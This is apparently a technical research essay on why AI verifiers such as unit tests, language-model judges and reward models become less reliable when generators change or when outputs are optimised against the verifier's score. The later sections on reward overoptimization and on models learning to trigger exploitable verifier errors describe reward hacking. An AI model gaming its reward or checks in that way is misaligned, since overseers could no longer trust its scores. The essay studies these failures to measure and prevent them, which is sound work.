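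These small numbers can correspond to large mistakes. Federici and colleagues prove that concept shift sets a minimum on the sum of a model's errors on the old and new distributions. Error here is the average number of bits by which the model's probabilities are worse than the true ones. When the two distributions are weighted equally, the minimum is twice the concept shift, so any verifier that uses only neatness has a combined error of at least 0.115 bits. A verifier achieves this minimum if it assigns neat solutions a 70% chance of being correct, which is the fraction of them that are correct in the pooled data. A verifier fitted to the old generator has no error of this kind on that generator's solutions, but an error of 0.43 bits on the new generator's.

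The last row of the table shows that using less of the input can reduce latent concept shift. A verifier that ignores even neatness gives every solution the old generator's overall rate of 55%. The new generator's rate is 58%, so this estimate is off by 3 points, compared with 28.5 for the verifier that uses neatness. But the verifier can't choose among candidates, because they all get the same score. Low latent concept shift is of little use unless the representation also predicts correctness well.

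Federici and colleagues give a more general example in which the input has two parts. Using only one part removes the concept shift, but using only the other can make it larger than using both. A method that only limits how much information a representation keeps may therefore discard the wrong part. They illustrate this with pictures of handwritten digits, coloured so that colour strongly predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. Classifiers that used only the digit's shape had lower test error than those that used colour, alone or with shape. Colour plays the same role as neatness does for the verifier, although it is much easier to see which feature to remove in a picture.

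Giving the representation Z the same distribution under both generators doesn't solve the problem either. Johansson and colleagues note that many methods train for this, and that the training objective doesn't measure the information about labels that gets lost. For example, Z could record only whether a solution has an even number of words. If half of each generator's solutions do, Z has the same distribution under both. But this parity is unrelated to correctness, so P(Y=1|Z) is the generator's overall accuracy, which changes whenever a new generator is more or less accurate.

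### When a score stays calibrated

A verifier's score is also a representation, because it reduces the input to one number. A score is calibrated on a generator if, for example, 90% of the outputs that score 0.9 are correct. A verifier that gives neat solutions 0.9 and messy ones 0.2 is perfectly calibrated on the old generator. On the new generator, 20% of the outputs that score 0.2 are still correct, but only 60% of those that score 0.9 are.

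Tasche's theorem applies with the score as Z, so a score that is calibrated on the old generator stays calibrated on every generator with overlap only if it is sufficient. If correctness is checkable and the labels have no errors, every output must therefore score 0 or 1. If graders randomly mis-mark 5% of solutions, the only possible scores are 0.95 and 0.05.

A score can be sufficient without being calibrated. Tasche cites a result that a score is sufficient exactly when P(Y|X) can be calculated from it. Suppose raters would approve one answer with probability 80% and another with probability 50%, and a verifier's score is always the square of the true probability. The verifier scores these answers 0.64 and 0.25, so it is badly calibrated. But a developer can learn from the old generator's labelled outputs that the true probability is the square root of the score. This conversion then works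 for any new generator with overlap, provided the raters' rule stays the same.

A calibration test on the old generator can therefore lead us to choose the wrong verifier. The verifier that uses only neatness passes perfectly, even though it fails when the generator changes. The verifier that reports squares needs only a single correction, but we would reject it because it fails the test.

With new labels, the developer could recalibrate the neatness verifier by changing its score for neat solutions from 0.9 to 0.6. Its predictions would then be right on average for this generator, but it still couldn't separate the 57 neat solutions that are correct from the 38 that are wrong. The next generator might need a different correction.

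A large enough shift can make even the order of the scores wrong. In the example, neat solutions are still more likely to be correct than messy ones because neat mistakes have become only 6 times as common relative to neat correct solutions. If that factor were above 36, neat solutions would be less likely to be correct than messy ones, and a verifier that picked the highest-scoring solution would pick from the worse group.

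A sufficient representation preserves the ranking of candidates under one kind of genuine concept shift. Suppose graders become stricter, and every old chance of passing maps to a new one, with higher chances staying higher. For example, 80% becomes 60% and 50% becomes 30%. Tasche proves that P(Y|Z) changes by the same mapping when Z is sufficient, so the scores need recalibrating but the best candidate stays the same. If graders instead started caring about something new, such as units, the order of two solutions could reverse even with a sufficient representation.

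### Is this only a badly trained verifier?

Some verifiers could be improved by learning to check the mathematics instead of the layout. If a verifier can learn a sufficient representation, training on many labelled examples of neat mistakes should help it do so. The old generator's data contain only five such mistakes in every 100 solutions, so a verifier can get most verdicts right without learning to recognise them. Better training data could solve this problem.

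However, a verifier with limited computation may have no sufficient representation. Suppose each problem asks for a different digit of pi beyond the trillionth decimal place, and the output is a single digit. A verifier with one second to decide and no stored table of digits can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A generator that guesses will be right about 10% of the time, and one that looks up the digits will nearly always be right. The best score is therefore about 0.1 for the guesser's answers and about 1 for the other generator's, and no amount of training on labels would give the verifier a score that suits both.

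Long proofs and large programs probably fall between this case and simple arithmetic. A verifier might check some steps properly and judge the rest by their style or by how often similar steps were correct in training. The more accurate its checks, the less its score depends on these training averages. The dependence disappears for every possible generator only if the verifier can fully determine whether an output is correct.

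Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, give a mathematical example of what happens when no sufficient representation is available. The input consists of at least two numbers between 0 and 1, and only the first, x₁, affects the label. The old inputs are spread evenly. The new distribution favours high values of x₁ and leaves the others as they were:

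```
P₁(x) / P₀(x) = 1 + ε(2x₁ − 1),      0 < ε < 1

P(Y=1 | x)    = σ( τ(x₁ − 1/2) ),    τ > 0
```

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, ε sets the size of the shift, and τ sets how strongly the label depends on x₁. P(Y|X) is the same under both distributions, and the full weights are smooth and bounded, so this is an easy case of covariate shift for a model that uses x₁.

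Now suppose the only available representation is x₂. Its distribution is the same before and after the shift, so every weight computed from it is exactly 1, with no error. But the chance of a positive label given x₂ has changed, because the new inputs have higher values of x₁. With ε = 0.8 and τ = 10, it rises from 50% to 67.5%. A model trained on the old data with these weights would still predict 50%.

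Jiao and colleagues prove that even the best possible predictor based on x₂ does worse than one based on x₁ by a fixed amount, however much labelled data is available. Their general error bound therefore has separate terms for inaccurate weights, for information about the label that is missing from Z, and for the average gap between the old and new versions of P(Y|Z). In the neatness example, the average gap is 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 points, which is the whole error in the estimated share of correct solutions.

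The example assumes a restricted representation and doesn't cover computing time. It shows what happens when a verifier can't use the feature that matters, but not how often this happens with real verifiers. The code verifier that caught fewer of other systems' natural mistakes may have relied on features that were less informative in the new programs, but its rejection rates alone can't show whether a better representation was available.

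### The attraction of weighting on Z

Weighting on a representation Z can be a good idea when Z is sufficient. Jiao and colleagues show that the weight on each value of Z is the average of the full weights over the old inputs that share that value. For neat solutions, this is (45 × 1.27 + 5 × 7.6)/50 = 1.9, as before.

If Z is sufficient, the averaging removes only variation unrelated to the label. Suppose a newer generator uses longer variable names and more blank lines, neither of which affects correctness. The full weights still vary with both, which makes estimates noisier for no benefit. In one of the simple models Jiao and colleagues analyse, an irrelevant feature with a shift of size τ multiplies the leading part of the estimation error by 1 + τ²/3. Ten such features with τ = 0.5 would more than double that part.

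If Z is not sufficient, the same averaging removes the correction the developer needs. The full weights were 1.27 for correct neat solutions and 7.6 for wrong ones, and that difference brought the estimate down from 86.5% to 58%. Averaging them to 1.9 reduces the estimate's variance but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

Jiao and colleagues also tested the method on six datasets, where they learned a representation and estimated the weights. It was more accurate than three variants that lacked the representation, the weights or the weighting on Z. On one synthetic dataset it scored 91.1%, compared with 81.6% when the weights used the original inputs. But when they used a network already trained on other images to recognise objects in photographs, the method was less accurate than all ten alternatives on three of four collections. None of these experiments involved verifiers. Jiao and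 colleagues note that measuring how sufficient the representations were would help to explain the results.

### Representations and missing overlap

Tasche's theorem assumes overlap, but a good representation can sometimes help even when the new generator writes outputs the old one never did. Suppose the new generator starts writing solutions as short computer programs. If Z records only whether recomputing the answer gives the stated result, a program and a page of arithmetic can have the same Z. The old labels then indicate how likely an output with that Z is to be correct, even though they include no programs.

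*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) works out when this succeeds. It assumes that the best prediction for each input is the same under every distribution, that the same set of best predictions occurs under each, and that the learner knows the old distribution perfectly. A predictor trained on the old distribution is then guaranteed to be as good as possible on the new one exactly when the representation keeps the information needed for the best predictions on both distributions and the same values of Z occur under both, though not necessarily equally often.

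It is hard to know whether Z keeps the necessary information about outputs nobody has labelled. Recomputing the answer is a reasonable test for programs, but we know this because we understand what a program does, not because of the old labels. Neatness would also divide both arithmetic and programs into the same two groups, so it would meet the requirement that the same values occur, but what it indicated about correctness in arithmetic could be completely wrong for programs.

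Ruan and colleagues prove that this outside knowledge is necessary. A representation chosen from the old data alone may beat a constant one, which gives every output the same score, on some new distribution outside that data. But for each such distribution, there are many others on which it does worse. The result counts conceivable distributions without weighting them by likelihood, so it doesn't imply that verifiers usually fail on new kinds of output. But a developer who expects a verifier to succeed on them has to rely on something besides its record on the old generator, such as an understanding of how its checks work or some labels from the new generator.

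## What acceptance means when the generator changes

A verifier's decision to accept or reject is a representation of the output, as neatness was. The share of accepted outputs that are correct can therefore change with the generator, even though the correctness of each output stays the same.

Measurements of unit tests and of language models acting as judges seem to conflict. Programs that pass unit tests are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them, but judges catch a weaker model's mistakes more easily.

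### Base rates and missed mistakes

Let p be the share of a generator's outputs that are correct, known as the base rate. Let t be the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted outputs that are correct:

```
P(correct | accepted) = p·t / ( p·t + (1 − p)·f )
```

| Generator | p | t | f | Accepted outputs that are correct |
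|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| Stronger, mistakes equally easy to spot | 80% | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Stronger, mistakes harder to spot | 80% | 95% | 50% | 88% |

Of 100 outputs from the weaker generator, the verifier accepts 28.5 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted outputs are correct. The stronger generator produces only 20 wrong outputs per 100, so its accepted outputs are more reliable even when the verifier accepts half of the wrong ones. If the verifier accepted all 20, it would be useless, but 79% of the accepted outputs would still be correct.

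The two effects separate cleanly when written as odds:

```
odds of being correct, given acceptance  =  p/(1 − p)  ×  t/f

Weaker generator:                            0.43  ×  4.75  =   2.0
Stronger, mistakes equally easy to spot:     4     ×  4.75  =  19
Stronger, mistakes harder to spot:           4     ×  1.9   =   7.6
```

Between the first line and the last, the higher base rate multiplies the odds that an accepted output is correct by 9.3, and the harder mistakes multiply them by 0.4. A study that reports only the share of accepted outputs that are correct can't show how much each change contributed.

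### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short Python tasks, come with unit tests that miss many cases. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add far more tests to the same tasks. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests as the verifier and treated a program as correct if it also passed the extended ones.

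The models ranged from older open ones, such as CodeGen and Vicuna 7B, through Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command family to GPT-4o. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 per task on MBPP+. Command Light generated 1,000 per task on HumanEval+ because its programs so rarely passed. Removing tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests left 150 tasks in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+.

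The share of passing programs that were wrong rose roughly linearly as the model's accuracy on single attempts fell, and this held across model families. For some weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could never catch up with GPT-4o by writing more programs until one passed.

One of the wrong programs, written by CodeGen, was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, but it also converted them to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

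Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, though the term usually means f, the share of wrong programs that pass. They also suggest that weaker models write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests, which is a claim about f. Their main result doesn't establish that claim, because a change in the base rate alone could produce the whole relation.

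Suppose a weak model passes the original tests 40% of the time and the extended tests 34% of the time, while a strong model passes them 80% and 70% of the time. Of the programs that pass the original tests, 85% of the weak model's and 87.5% of the strong model's are correct. But per 100 programs, the original tests accept 6 of the weak model's 66 wrong programs (9%) and 10 of the strong model's 30 (33%). The strong model's passing programs are more reliable, even though its wrong programs are over three times as likely to pass the original tests.

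The relation was steeper on the tasks with the weakest tests (70 of the 150 on HumanEval+ and 128 of the 321 on MBPP+), which also fits a base-rate explanation. Bayes' rule predicts a steeper relation when tests accept more wrong programs. If tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, raising the base rate of correct programs from 30% to 80% raises the share of passing programs that are correct from 90% to 99%. If they accept 40% of wrong ones, the same change raises it from 52% to 91%.

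The share of passing programs that were wrong also grew as a model made more attempts at a task. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a calculation based on Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. They assume the tests pass 25% of wrong programs on both kinds of task. A passing program is then correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. Easy tasks tend to yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks.

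Separating the base rate from f requires no new samples. For each model and task, the pass rates on the two suites give f directly:

```
f = ( pass rate on original tests − pass rate on all tests ) / ( 1 − pass rate on all tests )
```

A higher f for weaker models on the same tasks would support the idea that their programs exploit gaps in the tests. If f were equal or lower, the base rate would be a sufficient explanation.

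### Later work on tests

Later studies have mostly changed the tests instead of repeating the comparison with newer generators. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding generated tests to 257 problems cut f, the share of wrong programs that pass, from an average of 8.27% to 2.11%. If the tests accepted every correct program, this would raise the share of passing programs that are correct from 84% to 95% for a generator that is right 30% of the time, but only from 98% to 99.5% for one that is right 80% of the time. However, the added tests also rejected some supposedly correct programs on 134 of the 257 problems.

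Even when the tests stay the same, the share of passing programs that are wrong can depend on where the programs come from. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) asked models to repair faulty programs and used tests from LiveCodeBench, another set of coding problems. Experts found 4 of 216 passing repairs to be wrong (1.85%), compared with a reported 6.5% of 101 passing programs in a separate check of LiveCodeBench. The samples are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A repair starts from a program that is already nearly right, so most repairs may be correct, and the wrong ones may differ from the reference in only a few places.

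Stroebl and colleagues left open what would happen if models wrote the tests, which is often the only option outside a benchmark. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four recent models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human program and on wrong programs written for the same request. The last column divides the rate at which the suites accepted the correct program by the rate at which they accepted the wrong ones.

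| Test writer | Correct program passes (t) | Wrong program passes (f) | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56% | 87% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% | 2.6 |

Taken at face value, the ratios for two of these models imply that passing the model's own tests makes a program less likely to be correct. The ratios are rough because the figures for wrong programs come from only 7 to 20 software repositories per model, and the two rates cover different sets of repositories. Even so, passing a model's own tests is clearly much weaker evidence of correctness than passing HumanEval's tests, which by design rejected no correct programs in Stroebl and colleagues' analysis.

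Using a larger model to write the tests may not help much. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), replacing a 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one changed the accuracy of the selected programs by at most 1.2 points, apparently because the tests still omitted the behaviours that separate wrong programs from right ones. Deriving each test from the specification looks more promising. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that code passing all such tests was usually right, while code passing freely written tests was right only about half the time.

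### Language models as judges

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured t and f separately. They used each of 15 language models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both a generator and a verifier. They tested the models on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge problems and 901 problems of reasoning in ordinary language, all with known answers. Each model generated 64 responses per problem. The verifiers received a problem and a response, but not the known answer, and generated reasoning before giving a verdict.

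A weak model fails on many easy problems that a strong model always solves, so comparing all their mistakes would mix the effect of the generator with the difficulty of the problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured rejection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong response per generator, and they averaged the results over eight draws. They treated correct responses the same way.

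As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B (f in each case). Nearly all the verifiers accepted more wrong responses from stronger generators in all three subjects. Their acceptance of correct responses changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators.

The trend also held with a 235-billion-parameter verifier, with two other prompts, and with two verifiers that reasoned at length before judging. One of the prompts told the verifier to solve the problem itself first, so asking for more independent work didn't remove the effect.

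This is direct evidence against label shift, which would leave f unchanged. In the last row of the first table, the verifier accepts 86% of the stronger generator's outputs. A developer who assumed label shift and used the weaker generator's f would conclude that 88% of all the outputs and 97% of the accepted ones are correct. The actual figures are 80% and 88%.

A change in base rate can't directly explain what Zhou and colleagues found, because f is measured only on wrong responses, but it could contribute through marking errors. Suppose the marking wrongly fails 2% of correct responses. Then about 1% of the responses marked wrong are actually right for a generator that is right 30% of the time, and about 28% for one that is right 95% of the time. A judge that correctly accepts these mismarked responses will seem to miss more of the stronger generator's mistakes.

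Zhou and colleagues rechecked maths responses that their automatic marking had failed, using other matching programs and two language models. This would recover right answers in an unusual format, but not right answers that contradict a mistaken answer key. Still, marking errors could explain the entire fall from 68% to 17% only if about three-quarters of the Qwen3-32B responses marked wrong were actually right, which seems far too many for established benchmarks.

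### Surface errors as a proxy feature

One of the study's problems is to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum, which is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the response. A judge can catch a contradiction like this without being able to solve the problem.

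In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, strong generators were more likely to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. To check this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong responses for surface errors (contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers). The more capable the generator, the fewer of its wrong responses contained such errors.

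Like neatness, the absence of surface errors is a proxy for correctness. It becomes weaker evidence as generators improve, because fewer of their wrong responses contain such errors.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that judges depend on surface errors is indirect. Surface errors and rejection rates both fall across the same 15 generators, and other properties of the responses may change along with them. A better test would take wrong responses from the same generator and compare rejection rates for those with and without surface errors.

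Suppose the judge rejected 90% of wrong responses with a surface error and 15% of those without, whichever model wrote them. The overall rejection rates would then be 68% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for Qwen3-32B only if surface errors appeared in 71% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong responses and 3% of Qwen3-32B's. If they actually appeared in 30% of Qwen3-32B's, the expected rejection rate would be 37.5%, and something else would have to account for the rest of the fall to 17%. Zhou and colleagues looked for surface errors in the same responses that the verifiers judged, so their data should allow this comparison.

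### Olympiad proofs and newer generators

The models in the crossed study are no longer near the frontier, and most of its problems have short answers. *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), is a harder test. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent mathematics competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps and marked 1,080 as correct.

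Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. All three models also served as verifiers, and each caught Claude Sonnet 4's wrong steps most easily. This result agrees with Zhou and colleagues and doesn't rely on matching final answers to an answer key. But generator strength doesn't explain the whole order, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong steps were the hardest to catch even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions.

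Part of the difference may come from how the experts labelled the steps. They marked a step wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake, so one early error can produce a long run of wrong steps. A verifier that detects the first error may easily reject the rest. If Claude Sonnet 4 made its mistakes earlier or in more obvious places, its wrong steps would be easier to detect. Comparing only the first mistake in each solution, on problems that all three models got wrong, would remove much of this difference.

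*Hard2Verify* also shows that t can change. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, and the weaker ones accepted nearly every step, right or wrong. For these verifiers, t/f is close to 1, so the probability that an accepted step is correct is close to the generator's base rate.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) provides the cleanest replication. Its judges compare a correct answer with a deliberately flawed one, so exactly half the answers are wrong whichever model writes the flawed ones. For 200 questions, the researchers kept the correct answer, the type of error and the instructions the same, but had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the flawed answer instead of GPT-4o. All seven judges did worse, by 17.8 points on average. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of flaws as about equally subtle, so its ratings did not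 predict the drop.

Neither the base rate nor the choice of problems can explain that drop. However, these models wrote mistakes on request, which may differ from the mistakes they make when trying to be right. The judges' ranking stayed largely the same, which suggests that a developer can more safely use an older generator to choose a verifier than to estimate how often that verifier will be wrong.

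### Strength or similarity

Judges might also accept wrong answers from strong generators because the generator and judge are related. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so the largest figures from the crossed study may partly reflect similarities in how the two models reason.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models as solvers and verifiers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers helped less when their own answers were more similar to the solver's.

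*Verification Mirage* (2026) tried to separate the effect of similarity from the difficulty of spotting a generator's mistakes. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which of the six had written each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how easily verifiers in general accepted each generator's mistakes. The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a verifier that accepted 20% of another model's mistakes would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

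Similarity between the generator and the verifier is unlikely to explain all of Zhou and colleagues' results, because verifiers from several families showed the same trend. But similarity does make f depend on the verifier as well as the generator. If a developer upgrades to a stronger generator from the verifier's own family, f may rise both because the generator is stronger and because it is more similar to the verifier.

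### How both findings can hold

Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, while Zhou and colleagues' main result concerns the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. A stronger generator can raise the second share and still lower the first, because it makes fewer mistakes overall. The last row of the first table shows an example.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the accuracy of accepted responses, so their study shows both effects. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. Among the responses GPT-4o accepted, the gap was only 2.5 points. The larger model's accepted responses were still more accurate, as the base rate would suggest, but filtering improved the smaller model's accuracy more.

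Harder mistakes don't fully explain that difference either. Lu and colleagues define a verifier's gain as the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. In the first table, the gain is 37 points for the weaker generator and 15 for the stronger one with the same f, because the stronger one has less room to improve. Raising f to 50% reduces the stronger generator's gain to 8 points. A shrinking gain therefore doesn't by itself show that mistakes have become harder to spot.

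For a very accurate generator, odds are a better measure than accuracy of how informative a verdict is. On the same 181 problems, filtering with GPT-4o raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 93.8% to 95.4%. With the problems treated as one pool, acceptance raised the odds of a correct response from about 15 to 21, a factor of only 1.4, so most of the 95.4% accuracy comes from the generator. If GPT-4o accepted nearly all the correct responses, it must have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones.

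To estimate p, t and f separately for a new generator, a developer needs a random sample of its outputs, both accepted and rejected, with independent labels. Checking only accepted outputs shows how many are wrong, but not whether p or f is the cause. A sample with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs can be used to estimate t and f, but not p. Recording the counts for each problem also matters, because a stronger generator solves harder problems, and Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject correct answers to harder problems more often.

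The wrong outputs should come from the new generator, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) also argues. Collecting enough of them requires more samples as generators improve. A generator that is right 98% of the time produces about 20 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. If the verifier accepts 10 of them, a 95% confidence interval for f runs from roughly 30% to 70%. Using mistakes from an older generator would give a larger sample, but those mistakes may be easier for the verifier to catch.

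## What changes when outputs are chosen or trained by the verifier's score

Developers can optimise against a verifier's score by returning the highest-scoring of many samples or by training the generator to score well. For a single problem, two idealised kinds of this optimisation do not change the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, but accuracy can still fall sharply.

### Selection by score alone

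For one problem, let r(y) be the verifier's score for an output y, and let P₀ be the generator's distribution over outputs. Let F(r) be the share of the generator's outputs that score r or less, and F⁻(r) the share that score less than r. The system draws N independent outputs from P₀ and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

The best score is r when all N outputs score r or less but don't all score less than r. This has probability F(r)^N − F⁻(r)^N. Since only the score affected the choice, the returned output is then an ordinary draw from the generator's outputs with that score:

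```
P_N(y) = [ F(r)^N − F⁻(r)^N ] · P₀(y | r)               where r = r(y)

       = P₀(y) · [ F(r)^N − F⁻(r)^N ] / P₀(r)
```

Everything after P₀(y) in the second line depends only on the score.

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P₀) is the average of log(Q(y)/P₀(y)) over outputs from the new policy Q. If β is the strength of the penalty, the goal is to maximise the average score minus β times this divergence. Let Q* be the old distribution multiplied by exp(r/β), with a constant C that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then for any policy Q:

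```
Q*(y) = P₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / C

E_Q[ r(y) ] − β · KL( Q ‖ P₀ )  =  β · log C − β · KL( Q ‖ Q* )
```

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so Q* is the best possible policy.

Both methods multiply each output's old probability by a function of its score. In the neatness example, P(Y|Z) stayed fixed because the weights depended only on Z. Here Z is the score, so P(correct | problem, score) stays the same. If 80% of the old outputs with a certain score on this problem were correct, 80% of the new ones will be too.

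That conclusion is an inference from the two formulas, but published results support the formulas. When ties are negligible, the weight for best-of-N is N·F(r)^(N−1), which implies a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this expression for the divergence, and its figure of about 10 for N = 60,000 agrees with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the same optimum for the KL penalty. It adds that a developer could estimate the optimum's effects by importance weighting, which is unreliable where overlap is poor.

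The result holds for one problem at a time. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, 50% of outputs get a high score, and 90% of those are correct. On a hard problem, 5% get a high score, and 20% of those are correct. With one sample per problem, 84% of all high-scoring outputs are correct, because most come from easy problems. With the best of 20 samples per problem, nearly every easy problem and 64% of hard ones yield a high-scoring output, and the share of those outputs that are correct falls to 63%.

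For each problem, a high-scoring output is as likely to be correct as before, but hard problems now contribute more of the high scores, as with the easy and hard coding tasks of Stroebl and colleagues. The KL-penalised optimum can also cause this change in the mix of problems, because the constant C differs between them. A developer who looks only at pooled data would see concept shift.

### How accuracy can collapse

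Suppose a verifier sorts the outputs for one problem into three score bands:

| Score band | Share of outputs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 30% |
| Middle | 29% | 80% |
| High | 1% | 20% |

The high band might contain wrong answers with some rare property that the verifier overvalues. These answers hardly matter when the system takes one sample, but the chance of drawing at least one grows with the number of samples, N. The highest-scoring of the N samples comes from the low band with probability 0.7^N, from the high band with probability 1 − 0.99^N, and otherwise from the middle band.

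| Samples | From low band | From middle band | From high band | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 44% |
| 4 | 24% | 72% | 4% | 66% |
| 10 | 3% | 88% | 10% | 73% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 42% |
| 400 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 21% |

When the verifier's top-scoring output is chosen from 4, it is correct about 66% of the time, and when it is chosen from 400, about 21% of the time. Within each score band, outputs are correct exactly as often as before selection, so there is no concept shift at any score.

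Accuracy at the KL-penalised optimum also rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. If the bands score 0, 1 and 2, accuracy peaks at 60% when each extra point multiplies an output's weight by 7. It falls to 22% when the penalty is so weak that each point multiplies the weight by 1,000.

This kind of collapse can happen only if the share of correct outputs falls somewhere as the score rises. Increasing N never lowers the selected output's score, so more samples could not otherwise reduce accuracy on that problem.

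A developer who knew the three rates could rank the middle band first, and best of 400 would then be 80% correct. The old labels are enough in principle to estimate these rates, but a sample may include few or no outputs from the high band. There is a 37% chance that 100 labelled outputs from the generator include none from that band, and 1,000 would include only about ten.

### What training can add

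Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum. It adjusts parameters that affect all the generator's outputs, so making one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including those with the same score.

Suppose the middle band has 80 correct outputs, which write out each step, for every 20 wrong ones, which skip steps. If training makes the generator skip steps more often, the band might have 80 wrong outputs for every 80 correct ones. The verifier still gives them all the same score, but an output with that score now has a 50% chance of being correct instead of 80%. This is concept shift for the score, as it was for neatness.

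The KL divergence for one problem splits into the same two kinds of change:

```
KL( Q ‖ P₀ ) =  KL between the new and old distributions of scores

              + average KL among outputs that share a score
```

The second part is zero under best-of-N and at the exact optimum. Training can make it positive, but the meaning of a score changes only if the new mix of outputs with that score contains a different share of correct ones.

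Training can also make outputs with a given score more likely to be correct. When a verifier only accepts or rejects, selection alone can't raise accuracy on a problem above the share of accepted outputs that are correct before training. Training can raise accuracy past that limit if it increases this share.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that shows how much training on a verifier's score can differ from selecting outputs by it. Researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so wrong answers earned more than right ones. The model still scored 72% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. Reweighting each question's outputs by score would have made wrong answers more common on the reversed questions. The model evidently learned something from the other 60%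 that carried over to new questions.

According to Gupta and Joshi, such random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors a model can learn to trigger may make accuracy stall or collapse, even if they are rare at first. They also note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. These rates may understate how often a model finds exploitable errors during training, but nobody has measured this directly.

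### Experiments with a fixed labeller

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human raters, as Ackermann and colleagues later did, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this 6-billion-parameter model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. The gold model never changed, so each output's true score stayed the same.

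With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. These curves fitted the gain in gold score well:

```
Best-of-N:                gain = d · ( a − b·d )

Reinforcement learning:   gain = d · ( a − b·log d )
```

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with N up to 60,000.

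The best-of-N results help separate the two mechanisms. The generator was fixed and the system picked outputs by score alone, so selection could not have changed what a score meant for any given prompt. A changing mix of prompts could not explain the fall either, because every prompt contributes one output whatever N is. So for at least some prompts, the average gold score must have fallen over some range as the proxy score rose, as it does between the middle and high bands in the example.

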